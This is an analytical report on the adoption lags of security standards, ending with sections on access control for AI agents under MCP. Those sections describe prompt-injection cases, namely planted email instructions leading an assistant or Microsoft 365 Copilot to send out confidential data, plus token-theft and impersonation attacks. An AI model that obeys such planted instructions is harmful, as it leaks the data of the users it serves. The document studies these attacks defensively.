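Passing a compliance assessment did not guarantee safety. Heartland, a card payment processor, passed one in 2008. In January 2009 it announced a breach that exposed about 130 million cards. The intruders got in through SQL injection, which had been public knowledge for ten years. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and maintained that no breached company had been compliant at the time of its breach. That claim is almost impossible to disprove, because an investigator who looks hard enough after a break-in will usually find a broken rule.

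Compliance also lapses between assessments. Verizon, which carries out such assessments, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it checked in 2019 had kept meeting every requirement.

The common standard came 13.4 years after the web's release. A better starting point is January 2000, when a thief posted on a website thousands of card numbers stolen from the online music shop CD Universe. The standard came 4.9 years after that.

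### FedRAMP and other mandates

The US government used its buying power on cloud providers through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A 2002 law already required agencies to assess the security of their computer systems, so a provider selling the same cloud service to ten agencies might have to go through ten assessments. On 8 December 2011 the White House budget office created FedRAMP so that agencies could share a single assessment.

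A provider first documents how it meets a set of controls from NIST's general catalogue, about 300 for moderately sensitive data. An accredited outside assessor tests the service. A government agency reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the programme's early years, a board of officials from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration could also give provisional approval. Other agencies can reuse the assessment, and the provider has to keep scanning for flaws and reporting them.

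FedRAMP began work in June 2012 and approved its first provider that December. Agencies had until June 2014 to make the cloud services they already used comply, but many did not. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the programme, and one was using 90 cloud services outside it. Even so, the number of authorizations had grown from 390 to 926 in two years. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022, and in March 2025 the government began developing a faster version with more automated checks.

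FedRAMP began 5.7 years after Amazon opened S3. It could start fairly soon because NIST had already written the controls. However, it assesses only the provider's side of the service and leaves customers to set their own permissions. Amazon had held a FedRAMP authorization since 2013, six years before the Capital One breach.

Insurers could impose security rules by refusing to cover careless customers. In 2006, Anderson and Moore found that the market for cyber insurance was underdeveloped. Insurers struggled to price the risk because one worm can hit thousands of policyholders at once, and a company's safety depends partly on the other companies it connects to. By 2021, many insurers were asking for a second login factor before they would cover ransomware. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had misstated its use of a second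 factor. These demands came much too late to affect the early delays on the web or in the cloud.

Mandates can also fail to work as intended. The first Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) rules for the North American grid gave companies a reason to keep old serial connections. Governments in Europe and the United States once required the Open Systems Interconnection protocols, but those mandates gradually lost force because the internet's protocols already had so many users.

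### Installed base and equipment life

Equipment already in use delays adoption. Suppose owners replace equipment evenly over a lifetime of T years, and a share s of new purchases is secure. The secure share of all equipment after t years is then s × t/T until t reaches T, and it stays at s after that.

| Equipment life | Secure share of new purchases | Years until half of all equipment is secure |
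|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 100% | 2 |
| 4 years | 50% | 4 |
| 20 years | 100% | 10 |
| 20 years | 50% | 20 |
| Any | Under 50% | Never |

The last row matters most for industrial control systems. Long equipment life slows the shift to secure controllers, but if most buyers keep choosing controllers that use plain Modbus, secure ones will never become the majority.

Old equipment also affects new equipment that has to work with it. IPv6 spread slowly partly because it isn't directly compatible with the older version of the Internet Protocol, so early adopters had to run both. Keeping an old version available can also be dangerous. The POODLE attack worked on modern browsers because an attacker could make them fall back to an older protocol, SSL 3.0.

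How long hardware lasts can't explain the slowest changes on the web or in the cloud. Most websites did not need new machines to use HTTPS. Rented servers may last only days, yet in 2024 most newly started ones still allowed Amazon's older metadata service, because people created them from scripts and settings that can last much longer than any machine.

### Reusing an earlier standard

A committee that adapts a proven design has fewer technical questions to settle, and users may already have the software and skills they need. McQuistin and colleagues found some support for this in experts' judgements of whether IETF protocols had succeeded, with full data on 155 documents. Protocols that replaced an earlier version were more likely to be widely used. Protocols that only the two ends of a connection had to adopt also did better than those that might require changes across the whole internet.

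The sample is small, and the finding about replacements may have cause and effect backwards. The IETF is more likely to revise a protocol that people already use, so popularity could cause the revision.

Existing systems and experience shortened some of the delays for the four technologies. Phone flaws could go straight onto the existing CVE list. GIAC created its industrial certification in under a year because it already knew how to run exams. Cloud providers accepted SAML, an existing protocol, for company logins instead of inventing a new one.

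Reusing an existing standard shortens the work once somebody wants the result, but a suitable standard can also go unused. TLS 1.0 and Modbus/TCP both came out in 1999, and nobody published a standard combining them until 19 years later. The big cloud providers likewise built their own permission systems instead of using XACML.

### Comparing the causes

The table gives a judgement of how each cause affected each technology.

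| Cause | Web | Cloud | Phones | Industrial control systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Slower: visitors bore the risk | Mixed: customers bore most losses but often failed to act | Slower: app users bore the risk | Mixed: operators and the public shared losses |
| Small gain for early adopters | Slower, especially for DNSSEC | Little effect | Little effect | Some delay where old and new equipment had to communicate |
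| One owner | Absent | Faster after a decision | Faster on iPhones than on Android | Absent |
| Shocking incident | Little effect on HTTPS | Faster: Capital One | Faster: Path and Stagefright | Weak effect |
| Mandates | Faster for shops and federal sites | Faster for government suppliers | Faster: Google's contracts with manufacturers | Faster, mainly for the US grid |
| Installed base | Slower: old sites and settings | Slower: old scripts | Slower on Android | Much slower |
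| Reuse | Faster: HTTPS built on SSL | Faster for login, no help with permissions | Faster for flaw tracking | Came late |

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of seven causes, so ranking the causes from this table would be guesswork. Industrial systems, for example, differ from the cloud in almost every row. They have no single owner, their equipment lasts longer, and a new protocol has to work with older devices. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain the longer wait.

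Comparisons within one technology are more informative because much else stays the same. Amazon's metadata service offers a comparison between a voluntary option and a default. The Capital One breach had made the value of the safer version obvious, but few servers required it until Amazon began changing its defaults in 2023. Two years later, about half did. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, but the contrast suggests that changing a default increases adoption more than an incident and a voluntary option do together.

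The federal HTTPS order also suggests that mandates shorten delays, because federal sites tightened their settings much faster than the wider web did. Agencies received technical help too, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

Comparing iPhones with Android phones best shows how control over updates affected the delays. Apple's new permission rules reached nearly all its users within nine months, while Google's took about two years to reach half of Android devices. The phones also differed in price and age, but they were similar products sold in the same period.

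DNSSEC shows how much incentives can affect a protocol's adoption. In the Netherlands, most public-sector domains were signed by 2018, while banks had almost completely ignored DNSSEC, according to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018). The Dutch government expected public bodies to use DNSSEC or explain why not. The .nl registry gave a discount on signed names from 2012, and by 2020 more than half of all .nl names were signed, compared with under a tenth of domains worldwide. The protocol was the same everywhere, so its technical difficulty can't explain these differences.

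## Access control for AI agents

AI agents had an advantage over the earlier technologies because OAuth already existed. MCP's designers added OAuth rules four months after releasing the protocol, whereas Modbus took 19 years to get authentication after it moved to ordinary networks. But MCP's rules are optional, and many servers have no authentication. The rules also can't stop an attack that uses permissions the user has granted.

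### When agents and attacks on them began

Chatbots began to use outside tools on a large scale in 2023. On 23 March, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot do things like search for flights through other companies' services. OpenAI later replaced plugins with other ways to connect tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on 25 November 2024 and gave developers one format for connecting tools to many AI systems. In MCP, the AI application is the client, and the program that offers it tools is the server. March 2023 is a suitable starting point for questions about agents in general, and November 2024 for questions about MCP's own rules.

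The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, before either date, for an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Within days, Twitter users took over a bot that replied to posts about remote work and made it post absurd claims. The bot could only post messages, so the harm was mostly embarrassment. Like the Cabir worm on early phones, this attack hit a simpler generation of the technology.

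Most of the cases published over the next few years were researchers' demonstrations. An early case with clear harm came in February 2026 and involved Cline, a coding-agent company that used an AI agent to sort bug reports. According to the researcher who had found the weakness, an attacker hid instructions in a report and obtained the credentials for publishing Cline's software. About 4,000 people downloaded a tampered version before Cline withdrew it.

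The first known malicious MCP server, an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark, appeared in September 2025. Bucknall and colleagues report that it gained trust over 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. Because the malicious code was in the server itself, the attack did not require prompt injection.

### Permissions and strangers' text

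Access control can fail with an AI agent because the agent holds a user's permissions while reading text written by strangers. Suppose Dana lets an assistant read and send her email, then asks it to summarise the day's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward her latest bank statement to a certain address. The assistant's AI model receives Dana's request and the stranger's message as one stretch of text, and it may treat the instruction as part of its task. If it does, the assistant asks the email service to send the statement. The service sends it because the assistant's token is genuine, has not expired and allows sending.

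Websites can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from visitors' text, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text. Bucknall and colleagues compare attacks that exploit this weakness to phishing, which targets the person using a protocol rather than the protocol itself. People's susceptibility to scams changes little from year to year, but developers replace AI models every few months. The risk that remains even when a protocol has good rules is therefore harder to predict for agents, though a new model may resist attacks better than the last one.

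Access rules can still limit the damage. If Dana had granted permission only to read her email, the service would have refused to send the statement. But a general-purpose assistant doesn't know in advance which permissions a task will need. Under the November 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a client should request the permissions that the server specifies for the task. If the server specifies none, the client requests every permission on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only basic permissions, but each server's developer decides what goes on it.

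The rules leave the final choice to the user, who sees the request on a consent page. Few participants in the 2012 Berkeley study paid attention to Android's permission lists, which suggests that asking the user is a weak safeguard.

Permissions can also build up during a task. If a server replies that the agent needs another permission, the agent requests a new token. Under the July 2026 revision, clients should keep the permissions they had already requested when they do this (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). This saves the user from approving the same thing twice, but it may leave an agent hours into a task with far more access than its next step requires.

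### From no rules to OAuth

When the Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched in 2024, its core specification did not include authentication or authorization, though its designers said they were considering how to add them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, the designers originally intended it for a single application communicating with a program on the same computer. As with Modbus on its dedicated cables, anyone who could send a command was presumably entitled to send it. Developers then began running MCP servers on the internet.

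The Model Context Protocol (2025) added its first access rules on 26 March 2025. They built on the draft of OAuth 2.1 and required every client to use PKCE, which the IETF had developed to protect phone apps against stolen authorization codes. A server could issue its own access tokens, so the author of a small tool might have to build a login system. The revision of 18 June moved the issuing of tokens to a separate authorization server, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who worked on the rules. A company could then use the login system it already had.

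The June revision also dealt with stolen tokens. Suppose Dana's assistant connects to a recipe server that, unknown to her, a criminal runs:

1. The recipe server tells the assistant to get its token from Trackbook, the service that holds Dana's running log.
2. The assistant sends Dana to Trackbook's real login page, and she approves.
3. The assistant receives a Trackbook token and passes it to the recipe server, which can now read her log.

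The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June lists a requirement aimed at this attack. In step 2, the client has to state which server the token is for. Trackbook can then refuse the request or issue a token marked for the recipe server only, and Trackbook's own server must reject any token marked for another server, which is called an audience check. The check works only if the authorization server marks its tokens, and MCP requires clients to name the intended server even if the authorization server ignores it.

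A server must not forward a client's token to another service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that this can create a "confused deputy", a program that outsiders trick into using its legitimate access on their behalf.

The next two revisions came out on 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026. The July revision added a defence against the mix-up attack, in which a client sends one provider's authorization code to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a response names the authorization server that issued the code, clients must now check that name. The IETF had published this countermeasure more than two years before MCP existed. Tabata points out that none of the July changes to authorization was a new idea. MCP's designers had saved time by reusing OAuth, but they adopted some of its fixes one revision at a time.

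Server developers do not all move to a new version at once. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version.

### How an unknown program identifies itself

In an ordinary OAuth exchange, the outside site registers in advance, as Pacer did with Trackbook. This arrangement does not work with MCP because Dana can type the address of any server into her assistant, including one the assistant's developer has never heard of.

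The March 2025 rules recommended dynamic client registration, a method that the IETF had standardised in 2015. The assistant sends its name and return address to the authorization server, which stores them and replies with an identifier, so nobody has to fill in a form. Willison (2025) quotes the software engineer Kenton Varda as writing that "practically nobody" had implemented the method before MCP. Reusing this standard therefore brought little of the practical experience that usually comes with an old one.

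In August 2025, the Model Context Protocol blog described problems with how applications registered with servers. Each copy of an application usually registered separately, so someone who used the same assistant on a Windows computer and a Mac created two records. An administrator could end up with thousands of records for one application. Anyone on the internet could add more, and enough of them could overload the server.

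Impersonation was a bigger danger. An attacker could register under the name of a well-known assistant, give his own return address, and send Dana a link to the real login page. If she recognized the name and approved, the authorization server would send the code to the attacker.

The November 2025 revision made a different method the preferred one when client and server have no earlier relationship. The client's developer publishes a short file, called a client ID metadata document, on the developer's own website. It works like this:

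1. The assistant gives the file's web address as its identifier.
2. The authorization server fetches the file, which lists the application's name and permitted return addresses.
3. The server checks that the identifier in the file matches the address it came from, and that the requested return address is on the list.
4. It shows Dana the consent page.

An attacker can still claim a famous name in a published file, but the file's address will be on the attacker's domain, so a server can block unfamiliar domains or warn users about them. Every copy of the application shares one identifier, so the authorization server doesn't have to store a separate record for each one.

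The new method has a risk of its own, because the authorization server fetches an address supplied by a stranger, who could direct it to a private page inside the company's network. This technique, server-side request forgery, was used against Capital One, and the November specification warns developers to guard against it. The method also can't tell apart two programs on Dana's computer. Desktop applications often receive their codes at a local address, where malware can listen while claiming to be the real assistant. The blog suggested that developers could vouch for their applications with short-lived signed statements, and that operating systems might one day confirm which program is asking.

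Old clients and servers still depend on dynamic registration, so the November version kept it as a fallback. The July 2026 version deprecated it, which means it still works but will be removed in a future version. MCP's policy now requires at least 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it. If that applies here, dynamic registration will last until at least July 2027, more than two years after MCP adopted it.

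### Whether authorization is compulsory

Authorization is "OPTIONAL" in the March and November 2025 versions of the official MCP text and in the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Some accounts say that MCP servers have had to use OAuth since March 2025, but the official text does not support this.

The confusion probably comes from the requirements further down the page. Authorization is optional, but a developer who adds it to a server on the internet should follow MCP's rules, which require OAuth 2.1. Servers that run on the user's own computer are exempt from the OAuth rules and get their credentials from the computer's settings.

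### Flaws on live servers

The best evidence of what developers do comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). The study found 7,973 live servers by using two search engines for internet-connected devices to identify possible servers, then sending each one an MCP greeting to confirm it.

| Access control | Servers | Share |
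|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server with no authentication isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, including phone numbers and home addresses.

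The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. In 114 cases, anyone could anonymously register any return address, which allows the impersonation attack described above. On 81 servers, a client could skip PKCE or use its weak form. On 72, the consent page did not show where the code would go.

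These percentages describe a narrow group. The researchers could automate their tests only on servers that offered dynamic registration, so they began with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised it and removed most of those:

- 387 were duplicates.
- 32 turned out to need no authentication, and seven behaved abnormally.
- 573 were untestable. Company access controls blocked the researchers from 316 of these, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 did not really offer dynamic registration.

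All 119 servers therefore used dynamic registration by design, so the 96.6% figure can't be generalized to servers without it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the figure as though it covered servers with authorization in general. The 316 servers behind company controls were probably better protected than the ones that remained. The search engines may also have missed servers behind firewalls. The 40.55% figure comes from a less selective sample, but it counts internet addresses rather than separate services. If duplicates were as common among all the servers as among the smaller group, about a third of the total would be repeats.

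Most OAuth providers also have at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 providers, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. In that study, researchers could weaken PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but MCP developers seem to be making familiar mistakes somewhat more often, although open registration is specific to MCP.

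### The dispute over local servers

An MCP client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration file. In April 2026, the security company OX Security announced that MCP's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run code on the machine, and this applies to every product built on the kits. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports OX's estimate that up to 200,000 servers were at risk. OX had confirmed the problem on 7,374 public servers, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical commentary on MCP's design.

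OX had contacted Anthropic in January. Anthropic replied that local servers were meant to work this way and that the design was "a secure default". In Anthropic's view, the configuration belongs to the user, so the developer of an application must keep outsiders from changing it. The Model Context Protocol security policy now lists this behaviour as intentional and not a vulnerability.

The security company ARMO also disputed OX's description, pointing out that Jupyter, a popular tool for data analysis, has started programs from configuration files the same way since about 2015. Some code editors run commands from a project's files as soon as the user opens the folder, while MCP at least requires the user to approve each server.

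Both sides agree on what the software does. Anthropic's position is reasonable for a person who configures an assistant on their own laptop, since that person can already run any command. It is weaker for a web service that accepts settings from its customers, because the customer who writes the configuration doesn't own the machine. Other tools share this design, but that doesn't show it is safe for such a service. Makers of industrial controllers similarly argued that a device without authentication was working as designed.

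One proposed fix would have let clients start only servers with a verified description file. Bucknall and colleagues note that this would have broken the start-up process of every existing local server. All server developers would have had to publish such files, and all client developers would have had to check these files.

### The cost of changing MCP and who decides

Bucknall and colleagues use this dispute to argue that security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads, because more people have to change their software at roughly the same time. People used to a cheap, insecure product may also refuse to pay extra for security that they would have paid for at the outset. The developers of MCP's official server catalogue have already put off scanning the servers' source code until a later version.

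They claim only to have shown that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not to have measured one. The July 2026 revision is some evidence to the contrary, because it removed the opening handshake and the sessions that many servers relied on, so their developers had to rewrite code. MCP's maintainers can evidently still make disruptive changes when developers want the result, which in July was servers that were easier to run on a large scale. The same revision left authorization optional.

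A small group makes these decisions. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. It set up the foundation with OpenAI, Google and other companies as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation has eight top-tier members, the most its charter allows: Amazon's AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier of members shares one board seat, and everyone else has none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter because they contributed the original projects.

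Even fewer people control MCP's technical direction. Two lead maintainers have the final say, hold their positions for life and are the only people who can propose changes to how the project is run. Six core maintainers work under them. The community has no procedure for removing any of these eight people. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints most of the leaders, usually for two years, and participants can petition to have a leader removed. Even so, the most influential tenth of the IETF's contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its drafts in the 2010s.

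Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products or neglect security work that their employers don't want, though they don't accuse the leaders of doing either. They also accept that concentrated control might help security, because a few people can impose a safer design. MCP's leaders published four revisions in 20 months, while a typical IETF document in 2020 took more than three years. But they can't install those revisions on other people's servers the way Apple can install updates on iPhones.

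### Work at NIST, the IETF and in the EU

Formal standards bodies have started work on agents more recently. NIST asked the public for comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026 and launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. It has also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, that is, how an organisation can tell which agent is acting and what it may do. Writing in October, Bucknall and colleagues list the initiative's output so far as the request for comments and the concept paper, neither of which gives developers a specification to implement.

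MCP's access rules depend on two unfinished IETF documents, OAuth 2.1 and a draft of the new identification method. The slides *Client ID Metadata Document*, from the IETF's OAuth working group, show that the group had adopted the draft by November 2025, the month the method became MCP's preferred option. If the IETF changes either document before publication, MCP's developers may have to change their software again.

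Neither document solves the problem of limiting permissions when one agent hands work to another. If Dana's assistant asks a travel agent program to book a hotel, that program should get permission to book one room within her budget, not to do everything the assistant can do. Zhou and colleagues report that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, considers narrowing permissions this way an unresolved problem.

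European Union law presumes that companies following a harmonised standard meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission asked for standards to support its AI Act in May 2023, two months after OpenAI announced plugins. The request covers ten subjects, including cybersecurity and human oversight, but none is specific to agents. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. A developer can apply general security requirements to an agent, but these don't specify how the agent should prove whose permission it has.

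### Lags for MCP's access rules

The table uses months because the lags are so short. The last column counts from the malicious Postmark connector of September 2025.

| Event | Months from ChatGPT plugins | Months from MCP's release | Months from first MCP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 rules, March 2025 | 24 | 4 | −6 |
| Token audience checks, June 2025 | 27 | 7 | −3 |
| Client ID metadata documents, November 2025 | 32 | 12 | 2 |
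| Mix-up defence, July 2026 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Most remote servers use OAuth | 44 so far | 24 so far | 14 so far |

The last row is based on the assumption that OAuth's share, which was 30% when Zhou and colleagues counted, has not since risen above half. The row measures use of OAuth rather than compliance with MCP, because a server with no authentication also complies.

The negative lags show that MCP had access rules before the first known attack, but those rules would not have protected Postmark's customers. The victims had installed the connector themselves and given it their email, so it already had the access it needed.

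## Flaw tracking and professional bodies for AI agents

The CVE list, like OAuth, existed before AI agents did. Since August 2024, its rules have barred numbering authorities from rejecting a flaw just because the product uses AI, so coding errors in agent software get CVE numbers in the usual way. Prompt injection fits the CVE system less well because nobody knows how to repair it completely. OWASP published professional guidance before there was agreement on numbering, listing the risks for language-model applications within five months of the first ChatGPT plugins.

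### Three flaws with CVE numbers

In July 2025 the security company JFrog published CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, a free program that connects AI assistants on a user's computer to MCP servers on the internet. The server sent mcp-remote the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opened that address without checking it properly. A malicious server could hide a command in the address, and the user's computer would run it. The developer corrected this ordinary coding error in the next version.

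EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security revealed that an outsider could exploit it by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. It still gave the flaw a CVE number, as it had promised in 2024 to do for critical cloud flaws.

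Prompt injection can also affect software that customers install themselves. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), lists a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss bugs. The flaw could let an attacker use planted text to extract a private discussion.

| | mcp-remote | GitLab | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
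| CVE number | CVE-2025-6514 | CVE-2024-3303 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Type of flaw | Command injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Affected versions | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | 16.0 until the repairs in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 | None listed, because Microsoft runs the service |
| What users had to do | Install 0.1.16 | Install a repaired version | Nothing |

Microsoft and GitLab could repair their own products, but they could not make a language model ignore every planted instruction. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces the prompt injection entry from a standard catalogue of weakness types. The catalogue classifies prompt injection as a form of command injection, the type of flaw in mcp-remote. According to the entry, though, a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

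This makes it hard to say when a model is fixed. For example, a model might obey planted instructions 4% of the time, and retraining might cut that to 0.5%. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails would still succeed about five times, and might find a new wording that works more often. The retrained model would be safer, but a CVE record that listed it as the fixed version would mislead administrators.

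### Whether a model itself should get a number

The chip company NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE numbers should almost always go to the software around a model. It proposes two tests for numbering a model: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA argues that the answer to both is nearly always no. All models are open to manipulation, so a number for one model's susceptibility would give an administrator nothing to act on.

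NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database does what it was built to do and the fault is in the website that passes a stranger's text to it. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that somebody has trained on poisoned data so that a secret trigger makes it misbehave. That model is a specific file, so users can look for it and delete it.

NVIDIA's argument works well for EchoLeak. Copilot retrieved a stranger's email, combined it with confidential files and had a way to send data out, and Microsoft controlled all three. The argument is weaker when many products share a model. Suppose 500 companies have built agents on a model, and an update makes it much easier to hijack. If only applications can have CVE numbers, each company has to discover the problem and get a number for its own product. Log4j avoided this because the flaw in the shared component got a single number. A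 number for the faulty model version would be equally useful, and the problem would pass NVIDIA's second test because it is specific to that version.

According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, the CVE Program's working group on AI formed in August 2024. By January 2025 the group was drafting the programme's position on AI-related flaws (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). It also considered adding AI tags to records, according to an April update (CVE Program, 2025). In October it presented the board with a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files. The group had reached much the same view as NVIDIA, that most problems arise in applications rather than models, according to the CVE Program's October minutes. Board members wanted the playbook to distinguish more precisely between a vulnerability, a general weakness and a method of attack.

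The group produced that draft in about 14 months, while the board debated cloud flaws for more than seven years. The task is easier this time because the existing rules already allow numbers for flaws in AI products, and the playbook mainly has to explain how to apply those rules.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate AI vulnerability database with its own identifiers, severity scores and numbering authorities. It could record details that CVE has no field for, such as how often an attack succeeds. But EchoLeak would then have two identifiers that somebody would have to match, which is the problem MITRE created CVE to solve. The proposal's sample record also lists the affected products as Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, which is far too broad for an administrator to know what to repair. Adding fields to CVE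 records would be less disruptive.

Neither type of register would settle when to publish a flaw that cannot be fully fixed. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has a patch. Participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) questioned whether this could work when a patch might never come. They also worried that AI flaws attract so much attention that companies would rather not look for them.

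Many AI companies have not told researchers what to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, and 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Vendors generally updated their policies after academic papers and real incidents had revealed the risks.

### How many CVEs concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system used an actor-critic design, in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it. It put each record into one of three categories:

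| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Ordinary flaws in the software used to build or run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Flaws that involve attacks on AI itself, such as prompt injection | 0.52% | 670 |

The system then matched the last group to a list of attack types that NIST published in 2025. Some types had few CVEs, though disclosures of attacks on AI increased starting in 2024. Ordinary flaws were about twice as common as attacks on AI, which fits the working group's view that most problems are in the surrounding software.

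The totals are less certain than they look from the percentages, because AI-related flaws are rare in the list. If the system wrongly marked 0.5% of the unrelated records as AI-related, it would add about 630 false cases, almost a third of the total it found. CVE descriptions are also often too short to show whether a flaw involves AI. Maugeri recommends using the longer warnings that many records link to.

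Other counts differ widely. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites the security company Trend Micro, which counted more than 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025, more than Maugeri found in the whole period. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) used a narrow definition and found four in 2024, all involving prompt injection, and 13 in 2025 by the time it was written. These figures can't show whether AI products are becoming less secure. A count would be more useful if CNAs tagged AI-related records when they published them, an option the working group considered.

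### Funding, record volumes and missing details

The CVE Program had to handle these questions while its own funding was uncertain. In April 2025 CISA nearly let its contract with MITRE, which runs the programme, expire. That October, participants in a workshop for CNAs ranked funding as the programme's second-biggest problem, after data quality, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025). The immediate danger has passed, since CVE funding became a protected budget line in January 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter.

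The number of records then grew faster than forecasters expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025. For 2026, FIRST, the forum for response teams, predicted about 50,000, and the engineer Jerry Gamblin predicted 70,135. More than 100,000 had appeared by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

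Serious flaws account for part of the increase. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- or critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in July 2026. That was around five times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself.

In July 2026, more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum about AI's effects on the CVE Program. Many participants reported backlogs, duplicate reports and burnout (CVE Program, 2026). AI-written reports now often look professional even when they are wrong, so checking them takes longer. Participants also said that AI helped them draft records and reproduce flaws, but that for most teams this did not make up for the extra work. Overwhelmed people may be more likely to attend such a forum, so their answers may overstate the average burden.

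Gamblin told the forum that talk of a catastrophe was misplaced. In his view, CVE is a naming system, and more names mostly mean that people are finding and documenting more flaws. Attackers still exploit only a small fraction of them. But people still have to check each entry. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said the programme "will find a way to scale", while board member Katie Noble did not think it could keep up.

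A second agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose staff add severity scores and standard product names to CVE records, a process called enrichment. Scanners use the product names to match a record to the software on a company's computers. NIST has cut back on enrichment as its backlog has grown. *Policy Pulse* reports an inspector general's finding that the backlog had risen from about 13,000 records to more than 27,000 and could reach 60,000 in 2026.

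Losing NIST's severity scores may matter little. The inspector general found that about 80% of records already had a score when they arrived, and that NIST's scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time. Missing product names are a bigger problem, because CNAs are less consistent about supplying them. This particularly affects agents because many MCP servers are small, free programs that no scanner will recognise without a standard name. A newer CVE format lets CNAs identify a program by its address in a public software catalogue, which would suit these servers if CNAs use it.

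### Letting AI companies assign numbers

By August 2026 the CVE Program had given Anthropic and OpenAI temporary permission to number flaws that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions. Suppose Anthropic's model finds a flaw in a calendar server for MCP that a volunteer maintains:

1. A person at Anthropic confirms the flaw and records evidence that others can reproduce.
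2. Anthropic checks whether the volunteer is a CNA or has named one. If so, that CNA normally handles the number.
3. Otherwise, Anthropic tells the volunteer about the flaw, proposes a fix if it can, and explains that the volunteer may choose any CNA.
4. If no CNA has published a record after 72 hours, Anthropic may assign a number and publish one itself.

The pilot lasts six months, after which the programme will decide whether to continue, change or end it. Requiring a person to confirm each flaw should keep out many false reports. But 72 hours is very little time for a volunteer, and publishing flaws faster doesn't help users if nobody has time to fix them. The pilot covers flaws that AI finds rather than flaws in AI, so it doesn't settle whether a model can have a CVE number.

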